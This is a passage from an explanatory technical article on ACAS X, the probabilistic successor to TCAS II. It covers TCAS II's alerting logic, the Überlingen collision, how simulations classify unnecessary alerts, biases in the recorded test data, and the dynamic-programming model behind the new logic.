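# ACAS X as a precedent for probabilistic alerting tuned against nuisance alerts

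## What does an airborne collision avoidance system do, and why replace TCAS II?

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) is a family of systems that warn pilots when another aircraft is about to come dangerously close and tell them how to avoid it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began formal research on it in 2009, building on work at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. It succeeds TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System that large passenger aircraft carry worldwide. Engineers wrote the alerting rules of TCAS II by hand and revised them over several decades. For ACAS X, a computer works out the alerts in advance from a statistical model of how aircraft and pilots behave and a set of penalties, with a very high penalty for a near collision and a much lower one for disturbing the pilot. The designers then adjusted those penalties until the simulated system alerted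 less often than TCAS II while preventing more near collisions.

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) treats this step from written rules to a computed table as a case study for certifying other complex decision-making systems, including those with neural networks. How far the comparison applies depends partly on what was wrong with TCAS II, whose main fault was not a failure to prevent collisions.

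### The last layer of separation

An airborne collision avoidance system covers the final minute or so before a possible collision, when the measures that usually keep aircraft apart have failed. Before take-off, airspace design and flight planning keep routes separate, for instance by assigning odd altitudes to eastbound flights and even ones to westbound flights. In the air, controllers resolve the remaining conflicts, typically five to thirty minutes ahead, according to the FAA's *Concept of Operations for the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X* (2012). Where there is no controller, pilots watch for other aircraft and keep clear of those they see.

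*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) traces the effort to develop these systems to a 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon that killed 128 people. Two more collisions, over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986, led Congress to require the equipment. According to an introductory FAA booklet on TCAS II, earlier prototypes from the late 1960s and early 1970s worked properly in staged encounters, but the agency and the airlines expected them to produce so many unnecessary alarms around busy airports that crews would stop believing them.

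TCAS II interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio, and they reply with an identity and usually an altitude. It calculates the distance to each aircraft from how long the reply takes. It cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder. Engineers call the aircraft carrying the system the ownship and the other aircraft the intruder.

Pilots receive two kinds of message. A traffic advisory (TA) announces "Traffic, traffic" and highlights the intruder on a display, so that the crew can look for it and prepare; the crew should not manoeuvre on a TA alone. A resolution advisory (RA) instructs the pilot to climb, descend, level off or limit vertical speed. It is the RA that "alert" refers to from here on. TCAS II gives only vertical instructions, since airliners manoeuvre better vertically than sideways and can stay on their route while doing so. The main types are these:

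| Advisory | What the pilot must do |
|---|---|
| Climb or descend | Reach at least 1,500 ft/min in the given direction |
| Crossing climb or descend | The same, passing through the intruder's altitude |
| Maintain climb or descend | Keep up a vertical rate of 1,500 ft/min or more |
| Vertical speed limit | Not climb (or descend) at all, or not faster than 500, 1,000 or 2,000 ft/min |
| Level off | Bring the vertical rate to zero |
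| Increase climb or descend | Go to 2,500 ft/min after an earlier, weaker advisory |
| Reversal | Switch from climb to descend, or the other way |

An advisory is corrective if the pilot has to change the current vertical speed and preventive if the pilot only has to avoid certain changes to it. This difference strongly affects how disruptive an alert is.

An airborne collision avoidance system is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions (NMACs), in which two aircraft are less than 100 ft apart vertically and less than 500 ft apart horizontally at the same moment. Designers count NMACs rather than collisions so that a simulator can treat each aircraft as a point. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one NMAC in ten would be an actual collision.

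### How TCAS II decides

TCAS II's logic first assumes that both aircraft will keep their present course and speed, and computes the time left until they are closest. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) describes the steps that follow.

The central quantity is tau, the distance to the intruder divided by the speed at which that distance is shrinking. Between 5,000 and 10,000 ft, the threshold is 40 seconds for a TA and 25 seconds for an RA. From 20,000 ft upwards, the thresholds are 48 and 35 seconds. Two aircraft closing at 900 knots are still 6.25 nautical miles apart when tau reaches 25 seconds. At 60 knots they would be only 0.42 nautical miles apart, and a small turn could bring them together with almost no warning. The logic therefore uses a modified tau, which falls to zero at a fixed minimum distance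 (0.55 nautical miles between 5,000 and 10,000 ft), however slowly the aircraft converge.

An intruder becomes a threat only if it passes a range test and an altitude test. The range test compares modified tau with the time threshold. If the aircraft are already within a set vertical distance of each other (600 ft at most altitudes below 20,000 ft), the intruder passes the altitude test if it is projected to stay within that distance. If they are further apart, it passes if they are converging fast enough to reach the same altitude within a time limit, usually the one used in the range test. Other rules suppress alerts against intruders that will probably pass well to one side.

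TCAS II next chooses whether its own aircraft should climb or descend, a choice called the sense. The logic simulates a standard climb and descent. In both, the pilot does nothing for five seconds, then accelerates at 0.25 g to a vertical rate of 1,500 ft/min and holds it, while the intruder continues in a straight line. The logic favours the direction that does not cross the intruder's altitude, provided it gives the required separation, which is between 300 and 700 ft depending on altitude. Otherwise it generally chooses the direction that gives more separation. If the intruder also has TCAS II, the two units exchange messages so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends.

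After choosing a direction, the logic selects the weakest advisory that still gives the required separation. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the required separation is 400 ft and the chosen direction is down. The candidates are to limit the climb to 500 ft/min, stop climbing, descend at 1,500 ft/min, or descend at 2,500 ft/min. The first two give too little separation and the third gives enough, so the pilot hears "Descend, descend".

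The logic then repeats this calculation throughout the encounter. If the projected separation shrinks, it can strengthen the advisory or, under restrictive conditions, reverse it. It assumes that the pilot responds to these later instructions after 2.5 seconds, with an acceleration of 0.35 g. Once the aircraft have enough vertical room, it weakens a climb or descent advisory so that the pilot doesn't stray further than necessary from the assigned altitude.

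Katz and colleagues report estimates from simulation that TCAS II cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft carries it, and by about 62 when both carry it and both crews follow its advisories.

### When TCAS II alerts

Each RA triggers an automatic radio report, and US researchers have collected these reports together with radar data. More than four years of them, as Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos present them, divide up as follows:

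| Situation in which the RA occurred | Share of RAs |
|---|---|
| Visual separation, aircraft 500 ft apart vertically | 51% |
| Airport traffic pattern (the circuit that aircraft fly around an airfield) | 15% |
| Approaches to parallel runways | 12% |
| Controlled separation of 1,000 ft vertically | 6% |
| Other | 16% |

The first four rows are normal procedures and total 84%. The FAA's concept document gives the same total but applies it to terminal airspace, the busy zones around airports, so the figure may not hold for aircraft at cruising altitude. The categories show which procedure the aircraft were flying, not whether the alert was needed. The FAA thinks most of these alerts were unnecessary, meaning that no collision would have followed without them, but allows that some caught a pilot's blunder or a controller's error.

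The thresholds explain much of the pattern. Below 20,000 ft, two aircraft correctly flying level 500 ft apart are within the 600 ft limit and so meet the altitude condition for an alert, leaving only the range test to determine whether one follows. But the required separation at these altitudes is 400 ft or less, so a mild advisory such as "do not descend" is usually enough. This fits the FAA's observation that in about 80% of such level-flight and level-off encounters, the advisory required little or no change of path. On parallel approaches, however, nearly all advisories are corrective, and a crew that obeys may have to abandon the landing.

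The 1,000 ft cases come from the straight-line assumption. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 ft/min towards an assigned altitude 1,000 ft below another aircraft. When it is 1,400 ft below, the projection puts the two at the same altitude in 28 seconds, inside the 30-second limit that applies between 10,000 and 20,000 ft. The pilot plans to level off after another 400 ft, but the projection doesn't account for that. Such encounters make up only 6% of the American alerts but seem to dominate in Europe. *Separation Anxiety* (AeroSafety World, 2009) reported that nearly two-thirds of all European RAs were "adjust vertical speed" advisories, which occurred mainly in level-offs at 1,000 ft intervals. The two counts classify alerts differently, but they suggest that local traffic strongly affects how often a fixed rule disturbs pilots.

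Engineers had tried for years to reduce nuisance alerts by revising TCAS II's rules. Version 6.04a, from 1993, was aimed mainly at unwanted alerts at low altitude and during level-offs. Version 7.0, approved in 1997, added a filter for intruders that would pass at a safe horizontal distance. It also softened the first advisory when two equipped aircraft were converging vertically from well-separated altitudes. In that situation, earlier versions could issue a climb advisory to a descending pilot. According to the FAA's booklet, pilots did not follow most of these advisories, and controllers found it disruptive when they did. A high rate of unwanted alerts is therefore a safety problem as well as an annoyance, because an advisory gives no protection if the pilot disregards it.

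### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two crew were on crossing paths at 36,000 ft near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both aircraft had TCAS II. The sequence of events below follows the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* and the report of the official German inquiry by the BFU, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

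At 21:34:42 both crews received a TA. Seven seconds later the Zurich controller, working alone at two screens, told the Tupolev to descend. At 21:34:56 the two TCAS units issued coordinated RAs, telling the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the system was ordering a climb, but he was told that the controller was guiding them down, and the crew kept descending. The Boeing's crew followed their RA and descended too. At 21:35:10 the Boeing's unit called for a faster descent, and at 21:35:24 the Tupolev's called for a faster climb. Eight seconds later the aircraft collided at 34,890 ft, killing all 71 people aboard.

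TCAS II is deterministic, meaning that it predicts a single future for each aircraft, in which pilots who receive a climb advisory climb. Kochenderfer and his co-authors argued in 2012 that TCAS II would have prevented the collision if it had detected that the Tupolev was not complying and switched the Boeing's advisory from descend to climb. Version 7.0 allowed such reversals between two equipped aircraft, but its conditions did not cover a vertical chase, in which both aircraft climb or descend together and stay close in altitude. *Safety analysis of upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (2009) reports that the reversal logic rested on assumptions and engineering judgment that experience in service had called into question.

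Even the Boeing crew, which followed its advisory, did not respond as modeled. With the model's five-second delay and 0.25 g acceleration, the Boeing would have reached 1,500 ft/min about eight seconds after the advisory. By the BFU's timings, it took about 14 seconds, with a push of roughly 0.1 g.

The BFU found that the immediate causes of the accident were that air traffic control noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev's crew descended against the RA. The underlying causes it found were contradictory rules on whether TCAS or the controller had priority, and a practice of leaving one controller alone at night. The accident therefore cannot be blamed on straight-line prediction alone, but it does show that once a pilot departed from the expected response, the system kept strengthening advisories that depended on that response.

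### Why the rules were hard to change

Version 7.1 fixed the problem by easing the conditions for a reversal when two aircraft remain within 100 ft of each other vertically. It also replaced the instruction "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which some pilots had responded to by climbing or descending faster, with "Level off, level off". The revised standard was approved in June 2008, nearly six years after Überlingen. The software was not the only reason for the delay, since the inquiry did not report until May 2004 and the changes had to be validated in Europe and the United States. FlightGlobal reported an analysis that estimated the risk from version 7.0's weaknesses at one mid-air collision in European airspace every three years, more than 25 times the tolerable rate.

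Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues wrote in 2010 that TCAS II contained heuristic rules whose justification nobody could give any longer, and that a recent attempt to correct one part of the threat test had produced unexpected effects elsewhere. Engineers maintained the logic as pseudocode, a structured description that manufacturers translate into their own software. Michael Castle, an FAA contractor, said in a 2014 talk that only a small set of people really understood it (AeroSafety World, 2014).

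Any change also had to balance safety against disturbance. The new level-off instruction, for example, is stronger than some encounters require. The designers accepted this to make its meaning clear, and the FAA warned controllers to expect more unexpected level-offs. Meanwhile, satellite navigation was going to let aircraft fly closer together, and Kochenderfer and his co-authors expected TCAS II to alert too often in such traffic to be useful.

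### The ACAS X programme

The idea of computing the logic instead of writing it dates from work at Lincoln Laboratory in 2008. The FAA compared this approach with three alternatives, including continued modification of TCAS II, and chose it for its adaptability and its results in early simulations. In its 2012 document, the agency acknowledged the drawbacks that no regulator had ever certified such a logic and that engineers would lose the step-by-step description they could read and check.

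International standards have since followed. ICAO, the UN agency for civil aviation, circulated draft provisions for comment in 2020, and the FAA has issued a technical order that covers the first two variants below. TCAS II nevertheless remained the mandated system in 2025, and the two have to work side by side. The current variants are:

- **ACAS Xa** replaces TCAS II on large aircraft and uses the same set of vertical advisories.
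- **ACAS Xo** serves particular procedures, such as approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, in which the standard logic would alert too often.
- **ACAS Xu** is for unmanned aircraft and adds horizontal advisories to the vertical ones.
- **ACAS sXu** does the same for small unmanned aircraft.
- **ACAS Xr** extends the system to helicopters and other rotorcraft, a need that Katz and colleagues illustrate with the collision of a regional jet and an Army helicopter over Washington in January 2025.

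## How is an alert judged to have been unnecessary?

The American monitoring figures cannot show what would have happened without the alerts, because crews received them and often acted on them. Designers therefore use simulation, where they can run the same encounter twice, with and without the collision avoidance system.

### Flying the same encounter twice

Simulated encounters involve a good deal of chance. In the tool that Lincoln Laboratory used in 2010, a statistical model supplied each aircraft's starting position and a script of its turns, climbs and speed changes. The tool then added random errors to the sensor readings, with a standard deviation of 50 ft for distance and 10 degrees for bearing. If the two runs drew different random numbers, any difference between them might be due to chance.

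The standard remedy, as Kochenderfer and colleagues describe it in their 2010 report, is to give the runs with and without the system the same random seed, the number from which a computer generates its sequence of random values. The runs are then identical until the pilot responds to an alert and leaves the original path, which engineers call the nominal trajectory. The alert was necessary if the nominal trajectory ends in an NMAC and unnecessary if it does not, whatever happened in the run with the system.

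An alert is judged unnecessary in hindsight. Suppose a simulated intruder is climbing towards the ownship's altitude and the system alerts. With one random seed, the intruder levels off 400 ft below and the alert counts as unnecessary. With another, it keeps climbing and passes within 50 ft, so the same alert, given at the same moment on the same information, counts as necessary. If the chance of an NMAC at that moment was one in ten, an alert there will turn out to be unnecessary nine times in ten, even if giving it was the right decision, so the number of unnecessary alerts does not measure the number of mistakes.

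The test also has a hard cutoff. Two aircraft that would have passed one directly over the other with 120 ft between them do not count as an NMAC, so an alert that pushed them further apart was unnecessary. ICAO's definition is looser. It classes an RA as unnecessary if there was no risk of collision and would not have been one, as quoted in *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories* (Olszta and Olson, 2011). Few pilots would say that a 120 ft miss carried no risk of collision.

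### Six possible outcomes

Three yes-or-no questions classify each encounter: whether an alert was necessary, whether the system issued one, and whether an NMAC occurred with the system in use. Two of the eight combinations of answers are impossible, because if the system never alerts, the runs with and without it are identical and an NMAC occurs in both or in neither. The 2010 report names the other six. The last column below gives invented counts for 10,000 encounters.

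| Outcome | Alert necessary? | Alert issued? | NMAC with the system? | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rejection (CR) | No | No | No | 9,000 |
| Correct detection (CD) | Yes | Yes | No | 90 |
| False alarm (FA) | No | Yes | No | 890 |
| Missed detection (MD) | Yes | No | Yes | 5 |
| Induced conflict (IC) | No | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Late alert (LA) | Yes | Yes | Yes | 10 |

Some of these names are misleading. A "late alert" is any necessary alert that failed to prevent the NMAC, including a timely one that was too weak or sent the aircraft the wrong way. A "false alarm" does not imply a fault, since the intruder was real and may have been close.

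An induced conflict is an NMAC that would not have happened without the system's advisory. One simulated encounter in the 2010 report shows how an advisory can bring aircraft together. An intruder was climbing at about 1,800 ft/min when an early prototype of the new logic issued an advisory for the ownship to descend through the intruder's altitude. The intruder then began to level off while the ownship was still descending, and an NMAC followed. The prototype could not change an advisory after issuing it.

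The run without the system determines whether an alert was necessary, so that verdict does not depend on how the simulated pilot responds. The pilot's response does affect whether a necessary alert counts as a correct detection or a late alert, so with a slower pilot, some of the 90 correct detections above would become late alerts.

### From counts to rates

The usual measures follow directly from the six counts. These formulas assume that every encounter is equally likely.

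| Measure | Formula | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an alert | (CD + FA + IC + LA) / all encounters | 995 / 10,000 ≈ 0.10 |
| Risk ratio | (MD + IC + LA) / (CD + MD + LA) | 20 / 105 ≈ 0.19 |
| Unresolved part of the risk ratio | (MD + LA) / (CD + MD + LA) | 15 / 105 ≈ 0.14 |
| Induced part of the risk ratio | IC / (CD + MD + LA) | 5 / 105 ≈ 0.05 |
| Probability of an unnecessary alert | (FA + IC) / (FA + IC + CD + LA + MD) | 895 / 1,000 ≈ 0.90 |
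| Probability of a successful alert | (CD + FA) / (FA + IC + CD + LA + MD) | 980 / 1,000 = 0.98 |

Without the system, 105 of the 10,000 encounters would end in an NMAC. The system prevents 90 of these, fails to prevent 15 and causes five new ones, which leaves 20. A risk ratio of 0.19 means about 19% of the original risk remains. Separating the NMACs the system fails to prevent from those it causes matters because a system could reach the same total by preventing nearly all the original NMACs while causing many new ones, which pilots and regulators would find much harder to accept.

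The report defines the unnecessary alert rate as the probability that an issued alert is unnecessary, so the denominator ought to be the 995 alerts issued. The printed formula also includes the five missed detections, in which the system issued no alert. The difference is trivial here (0.895 against 0.899), but it grows for a system that rarely alerts. If a system issued ten alerts, five of them unnecessary, and missed 100 NMACs, half its alerts would be unnecessary, but the formula would give 5/110, or less than 0.05. A comparison that includes systems that rarely alert should divide by the number of alerts issued.

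The 2010 report applied the categories to 500,000 simulated encounters, comparing TCAS II version 7.1 with the prototype. Scaled to a million encounters, and leaving out altimeter error, the results were:

| Outcome | TCAS II | Prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rejection | 489,000 | 869,000 |
| False alarm | 508,000 | 128,000 |
| Correct detection | 2,930 | 2,880 |
| Missed detection | 0 | 63 |
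| Induced conflict | 36 | 85 |
| Late alert | 61 | 45 |

By the report's formula, 99.4% of TCAS II's alerts and 97.7% of the prototype's were unnecessary. The share hardly changed, although the number of false alarms fell by three-quarters, because only about one encounter in 321 would have ended in an NMAC without any system. Unnecessary alerts will therefore heavily outnumber necessary ones under almost any logic that alerts in time to help. The rate of alerts per encounter is more informative, but a system can easily lower it if more NMACs are acceptable. It therefore has to be read with the last three rows, where the prototype's NMAC total is about twice that of TCAS II.

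### Successful, unnecessary and unwanted

The report counts an alert as successful if the system issued it and no NMAC followed. Every false alarm meets that condition. In the invented example, 890 of the 980 successful alerts were also unnecessary, and a system that alerted in every encounter could score close to 100% on both measures. The success rate is useful only when compared with the rate of unnecessary alerts, for instance in a curve of one against the other.

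An unnecessary alert is not always a nuisance. Olszta and Olson examined 36,689 TCAS II alerts recorded in 2008 and 2009 around Boston, New York, Philadelphia, Dallas and Southern California. About two-thirds involved aircraft 500 ft apart vertically, which is normal spacing between an airliner under air traffic control and a light aircraft flying visually. The original designers of TCAS II chose the thresholds so that level aircraft with this spacing would receive a preventive advisory. If one of them suddenly climbed or descended towards the other, there might be very little time to react, and with the advisory the crew already knows which way not to go.

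The system mostly behaved as planned. When both aircraft were level and 500 ft apart, 90% of the encounters produced only preventive advisories. Olszta and Olson concluded that the burden on crews was probably small, that the added awareness might improve safety, and that anyone who wanted to remove these alerts had to consider what protection would be lost. However, they inferred the small burden from the type of advisory and did not measure workload or ask the pilots.

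Pilots also sometimes take a necessary alert for an error. They may do so when advised to descend through the altitude of an aircraft below, even if no other advisory would prevent a collision. Unlike "unnecessary", which describes the outcome of an encounter, "nuisance" describes how people receive the alert, which simulations of aircraft tracks cannot determine.

### What the designers of ACAS X measured

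For this reason the ACAS X team used several measures rather than a single count of unnecessary alerts. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes three groups of measures, covering safety, operational suitability and pilot acceptability.

Safety is measured by the risk ratio and its two parts, induced and unresolved NMACs. The team usually paid more attention to induced NMACs, but examined both so that a good overall figure would not hide a particular weakness.

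Operational suitability is about how much the alerts disturb normal traffic. The main measure is how often the system alerts in encounters that are not dangerous. Another is the rate of disruptive alerts. How disruptive an alert is depends on the difference between the aircraft's current vertical speed and the one the advisory demands. For an aircraft in level flight, an advisory to climb or descend at 1,500 ft/min is disruptive, but a preventive advisory is not. The team also counted "level off" as less disruptive, because pilots who receive it often intend to level off anyway. They calculated these rates separately for 500 ft spacing, 1,000 ft level-offs and parallel approaches, and examined the distribution of alerts by airspace, altitude, airport and type of operator.

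Pilot acceptability covers alerts that crews might misunderstand or distrust. The team counted reversals and crossings, and studied the timing, length and order of advisories. They accepted a reversal if the intruder had manoeuvred after the first advisory and created a vertical chase. Otherwise, they thought the system should have chosen a better first advisory. Holland and colleagues also inspected hundreds of encounters by hand. When they found behaviour they disliked, they described it in general terms so that a computer could count it across the whole set.

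Of these measures, only the risk ratio and its parts are based on comparing encounters with and without the system. The suitability measures are counts of alerts during normal procedures, on the assumption that most of those alerts are unwanted. The results therefore depend heavily on which encounters the designers simulate.

### Where the test encounters come from

Calculating a risk ratio requires encounters that end in NMACs, which are too rare in recorded traffic to give a reliable estimate. Lincoln Laboratory therefore built statistical models that generate new encounters. *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008) describes the model used to produce the main safety figures for ACAS X. The model is based on nine months of radar data from more than 120 FAA and Department of Defense sensors.

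According to Katz and colleagues, researchers build such a model by searching the radar tracks for close encounters, extracting variables such as speed and altitude, and fitting two Bayesian networks, which are statistical models that record how each variable depends on others. One network describes the situation at the start of an encounter, and the other describes how the variables change from one moment to the next. The dependencies are essential because aircraft at high altitude tend to fly faster, and a model that drew speed and altitude independently would produce flights that never occur. To create an encounter, the computer draws a starting situation from the first network and uses the second to move it forward step by step.

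The 2008 model is "correlated" because it generates both tracks together. Controllers' instructions often link the movements of the two aircraft, and drawing the tracks separately would lose that link. For aircraft flying visually and perhaps not in contact with a controller, the laboratory built a companion model that draws each track separately. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Uncorrelated encounter model of the National Airspace System version 1.0* (2008), such models cover close encounters that may arise after the standard means of separation have failed.

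Even among these encounters NMACs are uncommon, so the 2010 tests used importance sampling. The simulation deliberately draws dangerous encounters more often than the model would, then gives each one a weight *w* to compensate. If it draws a certain kind of encounter ten times too often, each example counts for a tenth. With *N* encounters, the estimated probability of an alert is

(1/*N*) × Σ *wᵢ fᵢ*

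where *fᵢ* is 1 if the system alerted in encounter *i* and 0 if it did not. To estimate the probability of an NMAC, the researchers replaced *fᵢ* with the probability that the aircraft were truly within 100 ft vertically, given the likely errors in their altimeters. Two aircraft that appear to pass 130 ft apart can thus contribute a fraction of an NMAC. Holland and colleagues generated millions of encounters from the American model and used a European one as a further check.

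To study particular procedures, the team built smaller models of 500 ft and 1,000 ft spacing, parallel approaches, and aircraft separated by three nautical miles en route. Kochenderfer and colleagues noted in 2012 that such models can deliberately include blunders by pilots or controllers that might take decades to record in useful numbers. The team also created stress tests by altering pairs of tracks from before TCAS was introduced until the encounters were unusually hard to resolve.

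To assess operational suitability, however, the team relied mainly on real encounters from the TCAS Resolution Advisory Monitoring System (TRAMS), the radar network that produced the monitoring figures. *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2017) describes it as 21 radars, nearly all at large airports, with a range of 60 nautical miles. Holland and colleagues replayed more than 100,000 TRAMS recordings in simulation with ACAS X and TCAS II.

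The recordings contain the real mix of routes, aircraft and procedures around busy airports, including habits that a modeler would be unlikely to think of. However, they include little cruising flight, and if both aircraft in an encounter received an RA, TRAMS stored the encounter twice.

### Counting alerts where the old system alerted

The more serious problem is that TRAMS includes an encounter only if TCAS II alerted. For example, an old system and a new one might each alert in 1,000 of 100,000 ordinary encounters, with both alerting in only 400. If a monitoring network stores only the old system's 1,000 and researchers replay them, the new system alerts in 400. It seems to have cut alerts by 60%, though both systems alert equally often across the full traffic. If the network had instead stored the encounters in which the new system alerted, the old one would seem to alert 60% less often.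 Replaying TCAS II on the same recordings makes the comparison consistent but does not recover the encounters that the network never stored.

Holland and colleagues replayed more than 27,000 encounters from the New York area, mapped the alerts and reported that ACAS X produced no new areas of frequent alerts. But TCAS II had alerted in every encounter on that map, so it could not have shown a place where ACAS X alerted often and TCAS II never did.

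The recorded tracks may also favour a system that alerts later, because they include the pilots' responses to TCAS II. Londner and Moss found that about 31% of TRAMS encounters began with a climb or descend advisory, and that pilots complied with 56% of these in the set they analysed. Roughly one recording in six therefore contains a vertical manoeuvre made in response to TCAS II. If ACAS X would have alerted a few seconds later than TCAS II, the replayed aircraft may already be moving apart by then, and an alert that ACAS X would have needed to give without the pilot's manoeuvre is not counted. Holland and colleagues do not describe a correction for this.

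The other test data have less of this selection problem, but they still have some. Encounter models include encounters based on loss of separation, whether or not TCAS II alerted, so they can reveal extra alerts from a new system. The prototype's 75% cut in false alarms was measured on such encounters, so the TRAMS filter cannot have produced it, although the prototype's logic was much simpler than that of the later ACAS X. But these encounters are close by design. Londner and Moss call them safety-critical and point out that the American model leaves out parallel approaches, where TCAS II is especially troublesome.

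The procedure models fill part of that gap because their designers choose the encounters by type of operation. The test programme as a whole could reveal increases in alerts. In 2012, it showed that ACAS X was still issuing over a third more alerts than TCAS II on parallel approaches.

Holland and colleagues provide evidence that does not depend on a sample of traffic. They plotted the advisories that ACAS X and TCAS II give when two level aircraft approach head-on, for every combination of relative altitude and time to closest approach. ACAS X alerted in a much smaller region and, except when strengthening an advisory, always later. In that geometry, there are few situations in which ACAS X would alert and TCAS II would not. Encounters between two level aircraft made up 57% of the alerts that Olszta and Olson classified, so the head-on plots cover part of an important category, but aircraft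 that are climbing, descending or turning need separate plots.

A large hidden increase in alerts therefore seems unlikely, but the percentage reductions measured on TRAMS are best read as the share of TCAS II's existing alerts that ACAS X would avoid, not as estimates of how much the total number of alerts would fall. Estimating the change in the total would require a sample of ordinary traffic, including the many encounters in which TCAS II gave no alert. The test data included such encounters only for the few procedures that the team chose to model.

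## How does dynamic programming turn a probabilistic model into an alerting rule?

The designers of ACAS X model an encounter as a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard mathematical model of repeated decisions under uncertainty. An MDP lists the situations that can arise (states), the choices available in each (actions), the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the penalty for each step. Dynamic programming then finds the action with the lowest expected total penalty in every state by starting at the moment of possible collision and working backwards. *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011) sets out an early version of the model in full.

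### The five variables

The transition probabilities of an MDP may depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to contain everything that affects what happens next. The vertical logic uses five variables, each of which takes a limited number of values:

| Variable | Values in the 2011 model | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude of the intruder relative to the ownship | −1,000 to 1,000 ft, every 100 ft | 21 |
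| Vertical rate of the ownship | −2,500 to 2,500 ft/min, every 250 ft/min | 21 |
| Vertical rate of the intruder | The same | 21 |
| Time to loss of horizontal separation (τ) | 0 to 40 seconds, every second | 41 |
| Advisory state | Which advisory is showing, and the seconds left until the pilot responds | 23 |

Multiplying the numbers in the last column gives about 8.7 million states. The model includes the advisory state because a pilot who received a climb advisory four seconds ago will soon start climbing, unlike a pilot who has received none. The advisory state also distinguishes a first alert from a reversal, which is penalized separately.

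The first advisory in this version is either a climb or a descent at 1,500 ft/min. The logic can later withdraw it, reverse it or strengthen it to 2,500 ft/min. It can also weaken an advisory that it has strengthened. This version has no preventive advisories such as "do not climb", so it could not have given the mild alerts that TCAS II gives to most level traffic 500 ft apart. Adding them is straightforward because computing time and storage grow only in proportion to the number of actions.

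### Why the horizontal motion becomes a single time

Adding variables increases the computation much more than adding actions does. In 2010, Kochenderfer and colleagues considered a full three-dimensional description, which needed 11 variables. With 21 values for each, it would have had 350 trillion states.

The solution depends on the advisories being only vertical. In *Collision Avoidance Using Partially Controlled Markov Decision Processes*, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos give three conditions under which the problem splits into a horizontal part and a vertical part. The horizontal motion must not depend on the advisories. The costs during the encounter must depend only on the vertical situation and the advisory. The encounter must end when the aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally, at a cost that depends only on their vertical separation. The only horizontal information the vertical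 logic then needs is τ, the time until the aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally. It resembles the tau of TCAS II, but TCAS II calculates a single value, whereas here τ has a probability distribution.

The computer solves the vertical problem separately for each value of τ. It also builds a second table, which gives the probability of each τ for any combination of distance, relative speed and direction of relative motion. In flight, the system combines the two:

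*J*(*a*) = Σₖ *Dₖ* × *Jₖ*(*a*)

*Dₖ* is the probability that *k* seconds remain, *Jₖ*(*a*) is the expected cost of action *a* if *k* seconds remain, and *J*(*a*) is the resulting average. An extra term covers the chance that the aircraft do not come within 500 ft horizontally during the period the table covers. The two tables together take 500 MB, while a single table for the whole problem would need more than a terabyte.

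Using a distribution also reduces alerts. In a million simulated encounters, nearly all close to head-on, the logic alerted 939,745 times when it used a single estimate of τ (distance divided by closing speed) and 540,113 times when it used the distribution. There was one NMAC with the single estimate and two with the distribution. The distribution accounts for the possibility that an intruder will pass to one side, even when that outcome is probable but can't be inferred from distance and closing speed alone.

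The split is an approximation. A pilot who turns in response to an advisory breaks the first condition. Two aircraft flying nearly parallel may stay within 500 ft horizontally for many seconds, but the model assumes the encounter ends once they get that close. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos added five extra steps at τ = 0 for this case, so that an alert could still be worthwhile.

### How the model moves the aircraft

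A pilot who is not following an advisory makes small random changes to the vertical rate. Each second, the model draws a vertical acceleration for each aircraft from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 ft/s². The uncertainty accumulates, so if two level aircraft are at the same altitude 20 seconds before they meet, their vertical separation at the meeting has a standard deviation of about 220 ft. If they are at the same altitude 30 seconds before they meet, it is about 400 ft.

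Dynamic programming needs a finite list of outcomes, so the computer replaces the normal distributions with five cases. Neither aircraft accelerates in the first case, which has a probability of 1/3. In each of the other four, one aircraft accelerates up or down by one standard deviation, with a probability of 1/6 per case. The printed values give only a third of the intended variance. To match it with the same probabilities, the accelerations would have to be √3 times larger. Either the report contains a misprint or its table was computed for steadier aircraft than the text describes.

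The new state usually falls between grid values, so the computer divides the probability among the neighbouring grid points, giving more to the closer ones. For example, if a move leads to a relative altitude of 130 ft, 70% of the probability goes to 100 ft and 30% to 200 ft.

In the simplest pilot model, as in the one TCAS II uses, the pilot has a fixed response to a first advisory, with a five-second delay. For later advisories, the pilot responds after three seconds and accelerates at a third of g. Real pilots vary far more. Kochenderfer and colleagues cite a study by James Kuchar and Ann Drumm of alerts around Boston in 2005 and 2006, in which only 13% of responses met the TCAS assumption. In 63%, the pilot moved in the right direction but more slowly or weakly than assumed. In the other 24%, the pilot moved in the opposite direction, in some cases probably because they had seen the other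 aircraft and judged the advisory unnecessary.

ACAS X therefore uses a random delay. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer tested a version in which a pilot who has not yet responded to a first advisory has a one-in-six chance of doing so each second, starting at once. The average delay is still five seconds, but about one pilot in six takes ten seconds or more. For later advisories the chance is one in four, which gives an average of three seconds. These delays follow a geometric distribution, so the chance of a response is the same however long the pilot has already waited. This makes the computation easier because the state no longer needs a countdown.

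### What each outcome costs

The simplest cost function has two terms. For an encounter ω,
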